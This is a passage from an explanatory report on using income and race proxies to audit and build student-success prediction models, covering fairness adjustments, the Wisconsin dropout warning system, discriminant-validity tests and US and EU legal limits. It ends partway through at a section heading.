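A more general case for proxies comes from Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*. They do not try to equalise selection rates. Their aim is multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within every group, including overlapping groups such as Black women. They proved that:

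error for the true group ≤ error for the proxy group + the smaller of *e* and √(*e* × *MSE*)

Here *e* is the share of people whom the proxy wrongly places in or out of the group, and *MSE* is the model's average squared prediction error. An analyst can calculate the right-hand side without knowing anyone's true group. Adjusting the model on the proxy groups can reduce both the proxy-group error and the *MSE*, which lowers the maximum possible error for the true groups.

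In one test, Bharti and colleagues hid data on Californians' race and predicted which of them earned over $50,000. For the race-based groups they list, their proxies misclassified between 3% and 12% of people. Adjusting a model on these proxy groups lowered the maximum error from 0.21 to 0.13. On chest X-rays, the same procedure lowered it from 0.42 to 0.13 for one model but made almost no difference to two others that were already well calibrated. They advise developers to pause deployment if the maximum error is too high and see whether an adjustment can reduce it.

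The guarantee is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because the error is averaged over the whole population, with everyone outside the group counted as zero. An error of 0.13 could mean that predictions are off by an average of 26 percentage points in a group that makes up half the population, or 52 points in a group that makes up a quarter.

With a weak SES proxy, the guarantee rules out very little. The proxy at the invented college puts 310 of 1,000 students in the wrong group. If the *MSE* is 0.15, the maximum error is at least 0.22, however well the model fits the proxy groups. For low-income students, who are a quarter of the total, that allows an average error of up to 86 points. A proxy with 90% sensitivity and precision would reduce that limit to 20 points.

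### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested how adjustments to final predictions affect students. They built a replica of an Ontario college's early warning system and treated it as a product that the college could not inspect or retrain. They applied six adjustments and measured the results on 42,138 student records not used in training.

The replica used funding source and first-generation status as inputs, but the researchers did not compare results across these groups. First-generation status was recorded for only 47% of students, and funding source mostly showed whether a student was domestic or international. The study compares students by age, gender and residency, so it does not test an SES proxy. It still shows what happens when an adjustment relies on a wrong assumption about who is disadvantaged.

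The table gives the results for residency. The gap, in percentage points, is the share of international students predicted to succeed minus the share for domestic students. Each pair of error rates lists domestic students first.

| Adjustment | Predictions changed | Gap | Struggling students missed | Successful students wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
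| One new cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 942 | 12 | 50% / 56% | 5% / 2% |
| Separate model for each group (Decoupled) | 0 | 16 | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
| Change uncertain predictions (Reject Option) | 1,141 | 21 | 38% / 58% | 12% / 2% |
| Change predictions with high bias scores (MBS) | 76 | 16 | 44% / 55% | 8% / 2% |
| Correct with a substitute model (Bias Mitigation) | 706 | 20 | 44% / 77% | 8% / 1% |
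| Same share predicted to succeed (GBCP) | 15,485 | −3 | 16% / 9% | 37% / 50% |

No adjustment reduced both kinds of error for both groups. GetFair narrowed the gap by predicting success for more domestic students, so it missed more who were struggling. GBCP nearly removed the gap, but only by flagging about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would then have about 100 flagged students per adviser in the first weeks of term.

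The same trade-off between errors appeared for gender. MBS almost eliminated the difference between men and women in how often the system recognised successful students, but it did this by changing many predictions to "will succeed". As a result, the share of struggling students the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the fairness figures improve while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

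#### When the smaller group is not the disadvantaged one

Reject Option and Bias Mitigation widened the residency gap because the researchers' versions of both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods made predictions for international students even more favourable. In an early warning system, a favourable prediction means that no adviser gets in touch, so with Bias Mitigation the college would overlook 77% of struggling international students, up from 56%.

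The researchers repeated the test, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject Option narrowed the gap to about 9 points, but missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. Bias Mitigation changed no predictions, because it could only correct a minority group. Neither rule for choosing the disadvantaged group identifies who is disadvantaged in the ordinary sense, so the college has to decide that on other grounds.

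The same mistake could easily happen with free-meal data. In a school district where 55% of pupils are eligible, a method that relies on group size would treat the better-off pupils as disadvantaged.

#### A group of 42 students

The smallest group in the test data was the 42 students not recorded as male or female, including those with no answer. Without adjustment, the system correctly identified 67% of the successful students in this group, compared with 97% of successful women and 93% of successful men. Reject Option raised the 67% to 72%.

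The rates imply that only 18 of the 42 students succeeded, so the improvement was one student, from 12 to 13. The number of struggling students the system missed rose from 7 to 10. The study's Decoupled method predicts failure for everyone in a group of fewer than 20 students, which would include the smallest groups in the FaiREO data.

The exact error rates may not apply elsewhere, since the researchers could not check their replica against the college's real system. The problem with group size is more general because it comes from the rule itself.

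### Texas test scores

Stinar and Bosch studied adjustments to the data and to final predictions in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (2022). They used a dataset covering over 5 million Texas students to predict who would pass a state test. They combined three types of model with four adjustments and found that fairness improved by 22% on average.

Results varied widely around this average. Reweighing reduced the gap in selection rates from 69 percentage points to 8 in one type of model, but increased it from 11 to 29 in another. The models also became almost useless, as their AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, fell from between 0.58 and 0.62 to between 0.38 and 0.53. A model that guesses at random selects about the same share of every group, so part of the gain in fairness may reflect worse predictions.

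The group labels were also incomplete. Each record had at most one demographic label, such as "female", "Hispanic" or "economic disadvantage". A poor Hispanic girl could appear under any of these, so the students without the "economic disadvantage" label must have included many who were poor. An adjustment that compares labelled students with the rest has the same problem as one based on a low-sensitivity proxy.

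One adjustment edited the data so that a model could no longer predict a student's group. As a result, some students recorded as female appeared in the group labelled "Asian". Stinar and Bosch concluded that such methods overgeneralise about groups, and that support based on the predictions may miss students who need it and go to others who do not. They did not measure how many students this would affect.

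### Checks before deployment

Before using an adjusted algorithm, an analyst should compare it with the original on data not used in training or adjustment. Xin and colleagues recommend treating a test based on proxy groups as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination, so an algorithm that passes still needs further checks.

One check is to look for gaps within each proxy group. In the honours example, the college originally selected 20% of the low-income students with the label and 37% of the better-off students with it. After the adjustment, it selected 20% and 53%. The adjustment closed the gap between the proxy groups, but the gap within the labelled group grew from 17 to 33 percentage points. If income is unavailable, another indicator that was not used to build the proxy, such as parental education, can give a rough version of this check.

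Results for very small groups should include student counts as well as percentages. The analyst should also check how the method handles groups that are too small, since some software switches to a default prediction without warning.

The analyst should then repeat the adjustment with different settings. For a transfer-credit proxy, this means moving the 15-credit cut-off and counting how many students get a different result. The analyst should also vary the fairness limit. When McConvey and colleagues required MBS to bring the residency gap within 5 points, the method predicted success for no students. With a limit of 10 points, it changed only 76 predictions.

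The most important check uses a validation sample with true incomes. Estimating the whole gap precisely requires incomes for hundreds of students, but the effect of an adjustment depends only on the students whose results it changes. In the honours example, the financial-aid office could look up the incomes of those 30 students and report only how many were low-income. The count would be zero, showing that the adjustment had failed. If an adjustment changes thousands of results, the office can check a random sample of them, keeping students who gained separate from those who lost.

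## Using proxies as inputs to decisions about students

An analyst who uses a proxy to check an algorithm applies it after the algorithm has scored the students, so a wrong label distorts the comparison between groups but doesn't change any student's score. When the proxy is an input, the algorithm uses it to calculate the score, and a student can lose a place or an offer of help because of a wrong label. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, recommend using demographic data for checks and advise against using it for predictions.

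Using the same field to make decisions and to audit them can also produce misleading results. If an early warning system gives transfer students lower scores, an audit that uses entry route as its proxy for income will show an apparent income gap in scores even if transfer students are no poorer than other students.

### How a model picks up income from other fields

A prediction model gives weight to any field that separated successful students from unsuccessful ones in past data. Some of these fields predict success only because they are related to income.

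Suppose 60% of low-income students and 80% of others graduate from a university, regardless of how they entered. Half of the transfer students are low-income, compared with a quarter of those who came from high school. Entry route adds nothing to the predictions of a model that includes each student's income. Without income, the model's best prediction is a 70% chance of graduating for every transfer student and 75% for every student from high school. Entry route now changes the prediction by 5 percentage points, which matches the formula for measured gaps.

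Income therefore still affects the predictions, but less accurately. A well-off transfer student with a true chance of 80% gets a prediction of 70%. A low-income student who came straight from high school, with a true chance of 60%, gets 75%, so is less likely to be offered help. Funding source and postcode can have the same effect, and a model with dozens of fields can combine many weak clues.

This can happen even when developers try to avoid it. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) built two models for Virginia's community colleges, one to predict whether a student would complete a course and the other to predict whether they would complete a degree. They did not use race, postcode or, by their account, any other measure of socioeconomic status. Yet more than half of the ten most important fields in each model had significantly different averages for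 Black and White students. The degree model also used students' financial-aid history, which partly reflects family income.

How well a model can infer protected attributes from other fields varies between universities and attributes. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tried to predict four protected attributes, including high financial need, from the other fields in a large US public university's data. These fields included transfer status, transferred credits, part-time status, test scores and first-term grades. They judged that only gender was plausibly encoded in these fields, which is evidence against using entry route and transfer credits as an income proxy at that university. However, they used logistic regression, which can miss complicated combinations of fields.

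Deleting every field related to income would also remove useful information. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxy variables from mediating variables. A pure proxy predicts the outcome only because of its link with the protected attribute. Their example is the cheese that the US government once gave to poor families. A model could infer who was poor from records of who received it. A mediating variable is affected by the attribute and also affects the outcome. For example, poverty can cause absences, and absences can lead any student to drop out. Schools can do something about absences, so deleting absence records would remove a useful warning sign.

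Transfer credits are partly a mediating variable when a model predicts on-time graduation, because they directly shorten the time to a degree. A postcode is usually closer to a pure proxy. If an analyst knows the incomes of a sample of students, comparing students with the same income helps to show which kind of variable a field is. A field that still predicts graduation among those students is more than a proxy for income.

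### Should a model include protected attributes?

Yu and colleagues used data on 93,457 residential students and 24,198 online students to predict who would not return after a year. They trained models with and without gender, minority status, first-generation status and high financial need, then tested them on students who entered in fall 2018.

Including the four attributes made almost no difference to accuracy. For residential students, the main model was right 83.9% of the time and identified 54.1% of those who left, with or without the attributes. Predicting that nobody would leave would have been right about 83.1% of the time. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without.

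The formal measures of fairness did not change significantly either, but the order of students by predicted risk shifted slightly. Among 14,275 residential students, including the attributes moved first-generation students down the risk list by an average of 62 places and other students up by 27. Students with high financial need moved down by 7 places, and the rest moved up by 7. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness, because it reduced the predicted risk of groups that had left more often in the past. They conclude that models should include the attributes, partly because leaving them out can amount to a "colorblind" approach that ignores structural inequality.

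Whether the shift benefits first-generation students depends on how the college uses the list. If a high risk score counts against a student, moving down the list benefits them. If the college offers help to students at the top, first-generation students become slightly less likely to get it, even though 17.9% of them left, compared with 13.5% of other students.

Baker and colleagues reply that the evidence for better predictions is mixed and that demographic inputs can make a model less useful to staff. Suppose homelessness causes some students to miss school and also, in other ways, makes it harder for them to graduate. A model that includes homelessness may give less weight to attendance, which the school can more easily improve. The model may also keep rating a student as high-risk after the school has helped, because the demographic field has not changed.

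Their second objection is that the outcome itself may be biased. They describe a study in which adding race improved predictions of course grades because students from a disadvantaged racial group received lower grades than others with the same assignment marks and participation. A warning that these students are at risk would not correct the instructors' grading, and might seem to justify it.

The argument about colour-blindness is harder to settle. Baker and colleagues accept that a model based only on behaviour and grades can lead staff to blame students for the effects of racism, such as harsher punishment for the same conduct. But they argue that including race can also mislead staff, who may conclude that a student's background explains the risk and that the school can do nothing about it.

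Yu and colleagues' results weaken the strongest claims on both sides. Attributes that barely change the predictions are unlikely to displace more useful fields, but a college also loses little by leaving them out. Baker and colleagues' recommendation seems the safer default for systems that show staff the reasons for each score. Under that recommendation, the college still has to record the attributes so that it can check the model.

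Adding a proxy label to a model is harder to justify than adding a true attribute. A "low-income" label calculated from entry route and transfer credits adds no information if the model already has those two fields, so it only gives staff a misleading reason for the score.

### Error rates in models that predict success

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used a national survey that followed US students from tenth grade in 2002. They trained models to predict which of those who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. The 27 predictors included demographic and socioeconomic traits, grades, and the share of pupils at the student's high school who received free or reduced-price lunches. On average, the models were correct about 77% of the time. The table shows results for one model, a random forest, which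 combines many decision trees.

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

The model was more likely to predict failure for Black and Hispanic students who graduated, and success for White and Asian students who did not. It also exaggerated the differences between groups. The gap between White and Black students was 16 percentage points in actual degree completion but 24 points in the predictions.

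Bird and colleagues' results for Virginia seem to show the opposite. Among students in the lowest 30% of predicted scores for completing a course, 47.2% of Black students and 53.8% of White students completed it. The model therefore overestimated Black students' chances of completion relative to White students' in this group.

To measure the effect on a support programme, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring White students on the at-risk list with the lowest-scoring Black students left off it, until the Black and White students on the list had the same completion rate. If a college helped the lowest-scoring tenth of students, these swaps would increase the number of Black students on the list by 23% and reduce the number of White students by 14%.

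Both patterns can occur in the same model. Black students in Virginia completed courses less often than White students (69% against 80%), so more of them scored below any given cut-off, including some who went on to succeed. But Black students also did worse than White students with the same score, perhaps because the data left out obstacles that affected them more. Bird and colleagues confirm that counting errors across all students would have shown the more familiar pattern. When a college has a limited number of support places, the comparison near the cut-off matters more, because a small change in score there decides who gets help.

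Adding race to the course model reduced this bias without making the model less accurate. Adding it to the degree model slightly increased the bias, and building a separate model for each race usually increased it much more. The results differed even though the same team built both models with data from the same colleges, so Yu and colleagues' finding at one university is weak evidence of what will happen elsewhere.

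The bias was more than twice as large for first-time students as for returning ones. A college knows little about new students beyond their background and enrolment details, so fields such as entry route may also have the most influence at this stage.

These figures compare racial groups, so they don't measure any gap by income, but Yu and colleagues did compare students by financial need. Among residential students, accuracy and the rates of false positives and false negatives differed between those with high need and the rest, whether or not the model included financial need.

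### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used free or reduced-price lunch status, a common proxy for income, as a direct input. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state's education department calculated risk scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9 from over 40 fields between 2012 and 2023. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* lists lunch status among these fields, along with race, test scores and disciplinary records. False alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points more common for Hispanic pupils.

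PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* reports that the system was right 97% of the time when it predicted that a pupil would graduate, but wrong about three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not. If it flags 100 of 1,000 pupils, about 25 of them will not graduate, and neither will about 27 of the other 900. The system would then be correct for about 898 pupils, while predicting that everyone will graduate would be correct for about 948. The flags are still informative, since flagged pupils are about eight times as likely as the others not to graduate. The state education department deliberately accepted more false alarms, which makes sense if flagged pupils are offered help that does no harm.

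*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. PBS Wisconsin reports that the researchers found no improvement in graduation among the pupils the system labelled high-risk. The department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did, so this result doesn't prove that the predictions were useless.

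Individual scores may also have been unnecessary. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigated the system, that data on whole schools or districts predicted dropout just as reliably, because Wisconsin is highly segregated. The state could therefore direct money and training to high-risk schools without labelling any pupil. In the study's 2025 published version, Perdomo and colleagues argue that their reasons for this approach still apply even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists.

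School-level data are a poor guide to one child's family income, but a programme for everyone at a school can run without identifying which pupils are poor. This approach would work less well at a university where low-income and better-off students take the same courses and leave at different rates, because no single course or department would contain most of the students at risk of leaving.

### How the harm depends on the decision

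#### Support programmes

At the invented college from the earlier example of measured gaps, the proxy labels 300 of 1,000 students low-income, with a sensitivity of 48% and a precision of 40%. If the college gives these students its 300 support places, 120 go to low-income students and 180 to better-off ones, while 130 low-income students get none. Choosing 300 students at random would reach about 75 low-income students, so the proxy is better than chance. With correct labels, the college could help all 250 low-income students and have 50 places left.

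A proxy based on a low number of transfer credits misses poor students who arrived with many. These students may need fewer courses to graduate, but they can still struggle to pay for rent or books.

If the programme is meant to prevent students from leaving, the college also needs to know how many places go to students who would otherwise not graduate. The invented college has 250 such students, 100 low-income and 150 better-off. The table uses the three versions of the proxy from the section on measuring gaps.

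| How the college fills 300 places | Low-income students reached | Likely non-graduates reached |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75 | 75 |
| By proxy, with errors unrelated to graduation | 120 | 84 |
| By proxy, with a label that reflects weak preparation | 120 | About 130 |
| By proxy, with a label that requires an application | 120 | 63 |

All three proxies select the same number of low-income students, but the last one selects fewer students who are unlikely to graduate than a random draw would. Sensitivity and precision for income are therefore not enough to judge a proxy for this purpose.

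Errors in predicting student success can also leave students without help. Gándara and Anahideh warn in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (2025) that a college could spend money on minority students who a model wrongly predicts will fail, while overlooking White and Asian students at greater risk. In the national survey data, the model wrongly predicted success for 65% of White students who did not earn a degree.

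A flag can also stigmatise a student. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a Black graduate from Kenosha said the system made students of colour feel separated from others. Another former student, whose schools had probably considered her high-risk, said the system labelled children without giving them a chance. Two Black students wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the words "high risk" discourage students who are already struggling. These accounts don't show how common such reactions are. Baker and colleagues also describe the risk that teachers will expect less of a flagged student and treat them in ways that make failure more likely.

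#### Admissions and scholarships

In admissions, a student can lose a place because a model wrongly predicts that they will fail. Suppose a college admitted only applicants the model predicted would graduate. At the error rates in the survey data, it would reject 210 of every 1,000 Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, compared with 190 for Black applicants, 120 for White applicants and 60 for Asian applicants. These figures are only illustrative, because the students in the survey had already enrolled and the model used first-year college grades, which an admissions office would not have.

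The college would also be unlikely to discover its mistakes, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done there. With a support programme, it can at least see whether the students it overlooked later left.

Income can affect decisions about students even when it is not an input. Baker and colleagues give the example of a master's programme that uses a model to select applicants by predicted success. If one group has done worse in the past for economic reasons, and the model learns this pattern, the programme will keep excluding members of that group, including those who would succeed.

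The same bias can help or harm a group of students, depending on how a college uses the model. Among students with the highest scores in Bird and colleagues' degree model, Black students completed degrees less often than White students with similar scores. If a college used these scores to award scholarships or honours places, Black students would benefit from the bias. If it used the model to find students at risk, some Black students would miss out on help.

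#### Course recommendations

A poor course recommendation usually does less harm to an individual student, who can ignore it. The larger risk is steering, or repeatedly directing a group towards some courses and away from others. Gándara and Anahideh warn that biased predictions could keep students of colour out of advanced courses. A recommender that uses transfer credits or entry route could do the same to low-income students.

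Steering students can make small differences between groups much larger. Suppose 52% of students with many transfer credits have chosen statistics over an easier course, compared with 48% of students with few. A simple recommender that suggests each group's more popular choice will suggest statistics to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If 60% of students take statistics when the system recommends it and 10% take it otherwise, the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 50. Next year's recommender will learn from these choices as though they were the students' own preferences.

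Baker and colleagues consider demographic inputs less risky when students make the final choice, but still warn of this kind of amplification. They suggest such inputs might help a system recommend a college that is unusually good at helping first-generation students graduate. A proxy would be less suitable for this because the benefit depends on correctly identifying first-generation students.

### Testing whether a model predicts success better than income

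Before using a model, a college can test whether its scores predict success better than they predict family income. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) introduces a statistical test for this property, which psychologists call discriminant validity. A questionnaire about depression, for example, should measure depression better than it measures anxiety.

The version of the test for several outcomes works as follows:

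1. Choose the outcomes that the score is meant to predict and one that it should not. For a law school, the first set could be first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and the unwanted outcome could be race, gender or family income.
2. Convert the scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using students set aside for this purpose. The same score might mean a 60% chance of good grades and an 8% chance of having a high family income.
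3. Calculate the prediction error for each student and outcome. One common measure, log loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened.
4. Rank each student's errors from smallest to largest. With three intended outcomes and one unwanted outcome, the unwanted one would have an average rank of 2.5 if the score predicted all four equally well.
5. Shuffle each student's errors among the outcomes many times to see how high the average rank of the unwanted outcome could be by chance. The model passes if the real average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

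Passing is evidence that the score predicts the intended outcomes better, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to detect the difference. Coston recommends testing more students first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering what it is meant to predict.

Coston applied the test to a model that used undergraduate grades and law-school admission test scores to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

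The model failed for family income too, but this result is weak evidence about whether the scores reflected income. Coston counted only the top of five income categories as "high income", which was about 8% of applicants. If the scores contained no information about income, every applicant's predicted chance of being in that category would be 8%. For the 92% who were not in it, the error would be −ln(0.92), or about 0.08. If the scores contained no information about grades, everyone's predicted chance of being above the median would be 50%, with an error of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Income would therefore seem better predicted than grades for 92% of applicants, the same share that Coston found.

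The AUC, which does not depend on group sizes, was only 0.54 for high income, barely better than guessing. For race it was 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades. The model therefore separated White applicants from others well, although part of its failure on race may also come from unequal group sizes, since 93% of applicants were recorded as White. A more informative test for income would divide applicants near the median income.

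The test also requires real incomes, since a model that uses entry route and transfer credits could fail for a proxy group simply because those fields also define the group.

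## Getting the true attribute, or doing without it, within the law

Testing a proxy properly requires the real attribute for at least some students. An analyst can ask students for it, link their records to files that contain it, or have another organisation hold it and report only group results. Some fairness methods use no group labels. CDT (2024), a US digital-rights group, lists similar options alongside proxies and inference. Each option has drawbacks, and the law often restricts the use of race more tightly than the use of income.

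### Asking students

A voluntary survey is the most direct option, but some students will decline. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit research group, notes that self-reported data are often incomplete and unrepresentative, partly because people have little incentive to answer. The response rate alone does not show how much the missing answers distort the results. In the table, 55% of students at the invented college answer a question about income. Low-income students answer less often than others, and in both groups the students who answer are more likely to graduate than those who don't.

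| | Answered | Did not answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Their graduation rate | 72% | 52% | 60% |
| Other students | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Their graduation rate | 82% | 77% | 80% |

The survey finds a graduation gap of 10 percentage points, half the true gap. The analyst could give more weight to respondents whose grades and entry route resemble those of non-respondents, but this corrects only for differences the university has on record. Choosing 200 students at random and pursuing them with reminders and a small payment may be better. The margin of error would be about 15 points, but if nearly all 200 replied, the result would not depend on who volunteered.

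Surveys usually work better for race than for income, because students can report their own race but many do not know what their parents earn. A survey can cover parents' education and jobs instead, though these are different parts of SES from income. It should take place when students enter, because a later survey misses those who have already left.

### Linking to aid or tax records

Linkage takes income from a second file, such as tax or aid records, so it doesn't depend on students' answers. Someone with access to both files matches them by name, date of birth or an identity number, copies the income into the education data and deletes the identifying details. The result is only as complete as the second file. Aid records leave out students who never applied for aid, and even the tax study of California pupils underrepresented the poorest families.

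Tax records also cover only income, because US tax returns don't record race. A university needs the government's agreement to use them, which may be realistic for a large research project but not for a yearly check of an early warning system. The university's own aid office is a more practical source.

### Letting a third party hold the attribute

Wang and colleagues describe three roles for a trusted third party. It can test a finished model for fairness, tell the developers how strongly a field such as postcode is related to the attribute, or process the training data to reduce bias. For a test, the university sends the third party each student's identifier, prediction and outcome. The third party adds each student's income and returns only totals, for example that the model missed 44 of the 100 low-income students who left and 60 of the 150 other students who left.

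Totals can still reveal whether an individual student is low-income. If one report counts 250 low-income students and a second, which leaves out one known student, counts 249, anyone with both reports knows this student is low-income. The data holder therefore has to limit repeated requests and withhold results for very small groups.

Wang and colleagues point out other problems. Some people don't trust third parties with their data, every additional organisation is another place from which data can leak, and the legal and administrative work is expensive. The developers also cannot inspect the attribute when a result looks wrong. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government body, explored such "data intermediaries" together with proxies in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022). A university can avoid some of these problems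 by having its aid office hold the income data.

### Fairness methods without group labels

If no attribute is available, a developer can try to improve results for the students whom the model serves worst, whoever they are. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which Wang and colleagues attribute to Hashimoto and others, is one way to do this. Ordinary training minimises the average error across all students, while DRO gives students different weights and minimises the average error under the most unfavourable weights allowed.

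In a simple version, the weights must average 1, none can be negative, and their variance cannot exceed a limit ρ. Training repeats two steps:

1. Find the weights that make the current model's average error as large as possible. These give more weight to students with large errors.
2. Adjust the model to reduce the error under those weights.

As long as no weight has to be cut off at zero, the quantity that DRO minimises is:

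worst-case error = average error + √ρ × standard deviation of the errors

The developer chooses ρ according to the smallest group that needs protection. Counting only the members of a group that makes up a share α of students requires weights with a variance of 1/α − 1, so protecting every group of at least a quarter of students requires a ρ of 3. Lowering the worst-case error then lowers an upper limit on the average error of every such group, including low-income students.

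The weights may have little to do with income. Suppose the invented college's early warning system has an error of 0.8 for 200 students, 60 of them low-income, and 0.1 for the other 800. With ρ at 3, each of the 200 gets a weight of about 4.5 and every other student about 0.13. The 200 badly predicted students now have 89% of the total weight, but low-income students' share has risen only from 25% to 29%.

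The other 140 badly predicted students might have left because of an illness that no model could predict, or their records might contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that DRO can be overly sensitive to such outliers, and that the "least advantaged" group may consist mainly of cases the model gets wrong. The guarantee is also loose, because the worst-case error in this example is 0.72 while low-income students have an average error of 0.27. Training could lower the worst-case error to 0.5 and still raise the average error for low-income students.

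Later methods reduce the problem with outliers. One, called ARL, trains a second model to find kinds of student for whom errors are common, and gives them more weight. Another, called Sure, does this only where the error rate is too high to be explained by chance. Neither guarantees that the students it finds belong to a particular social group. According to Wang and colleagues, experiments show that helping the worst-served group does not necessarily equalise selection rates, though in some studies it narrowed gaps in error rates.

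A different approach requires the model to make similar predictions for similar students. This also needs no group labels, but someone has to decide which students are similar. If two students have the same grades but one has 20 more transfer credits, the method cannot determine whether that difference should matter.

These methods are useful to a college that only wants to reduce the number of students who get poor predictions. But it needs income data for some students if it also wants to know whether low-income students have benefited.

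### US rules on student records

The main US student-privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), protects race and income when they are part of a student's record. A school or college generally needs consent before it discloses an identifiable record. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college, and the student gives it after that. Consent is not needed for staff who need the record for their work, or for organisations that carry out certain studies for the institution, such as how to improve teaching. Those organisations must sign an agreement and destroy the records afterwards. An institution can also release data without consent if nobody could reasonably identify a student from it.

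Separate laws also restrict the records that indicate income. Under the National School Lunch Act, a school may share a pupil's name and meal eligibility without parental consent only for certain purposes, including running federal and state education programmes. The household income on the application form has stronger protection. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. An outside researcher testing an algorithm will often need parents' consent or totals that identify no child.

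Colleges may use data from the federal aid form mainly to award and administer student aid. Since the 2024–25 form, much of the income information has come directly from the tax authority, and tax-confidentiality law further limits its use. An analyst should ask the aid office which fields come from tax returns and whether a fairness audit is a permitted use. The office must be allowed to use the data for the audit even if it shares only counts.

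### US rules on race and its stand-ins

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from considering race in admissions. The case was about choosing applicants, so it did not forbid colleges to compare their results by race afterwards. It also did not stop them from favouring low-income applicants, because income, unlike race, is not a protected attribute under federal civil-rights law.

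The harder legal question is whether a college may choose a criterion such as income because it expects to admit more minority students that way. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's admissions policy, which considered free-meal eligibility among other factors, but not applicants' race. Opponents argued that the policy was designed to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

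The Trump administration's Education Department took a stricter view in a February 2025 memo, declaring that any consideration of race in admissions, financial aid, hiring or other parts of student life would violate civil-rights law. A federal court ruled against the memo that August (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025), but the department said it was still enforcing civil-rights law "at an unprecedented level".

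By then the Justice Department had issued its own guidance (29 July 2025) for all organisations that receive federal money. *Justice Department Declares DEI Unlawful* (Alonso, 2025) reported that it went further than the Education Department's memo by warning against proxies for race, such as recruiting in areas where most residents belong to minorities. Organisations that ignore the warning risk losing grants. *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2025) lists socioeconomic and first-generation status among the criteria that the guidance discourages in hiring.

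The guidance focuses on why an organisation chose a criterion. The department objects to a scholarship for first-generation students if its purpose is to increase the number of students from a particular racial group, but accepts financial hardship as a criterion if the college applies it without racial goals. The recommended practices are not binding, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the guidance is not based on any change in the law by Congress or the courts. A college could still face an investigation before a court decides whether the department's interpretation is right.

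Under this interpretation, if a college reserved scholarships for FaiREO's "Minorities, low-income" group, the group's name could be evidence that the college was using transfer credits as a proxy for race. Verified family income would measure financial need more accurately and be easier to defend.

#### The end of Landscape

Legal uncertainty has also made area measures harder to obtain. From 2016, the College Board's Landscape tool gave admissions officers information about applicants' high schools and neighbourhoods. The College Board's *An Update on Landscape*, which announced the tool's end in 2025, says that Landscape never used data on race and attributes the decision to changing federal and state policy on the use of "demographic and geographic information in admissions". Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *College Board ends tool that helped colleges find disadvantaged students*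 also points to pressure from the Trump administration and legal scrutiny from Students for Fair Admissions, which won the 2023 case.

A 2022 Brookings study quoted by Black Enterprise found that disadvantaged applicants were more likely to be admitted after universities adopted Landscape, but no more likely to enrol. Colleges can still build similar measures from public census data, but each will have to choose and defend its own method.

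### EU rules

#### High-risk uses in education

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who gets into a school or university. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples. An automated system that uses income, expenses and family size to decide who qualifies for a scholarship is high-risk. A tool that suggests degree programmes to pupils based on their stated preferences is not, because it does not determine admission. Software that reviews an admissions committee's past decisions can qualify for an exemption, which helps fairness audits.

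Early warning systems might also qualify, though they are not among these examples. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A university would need to consider what its system predicts and how staff use the result.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the education uses. Systems in use before then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

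#### Permission to use sensitive data

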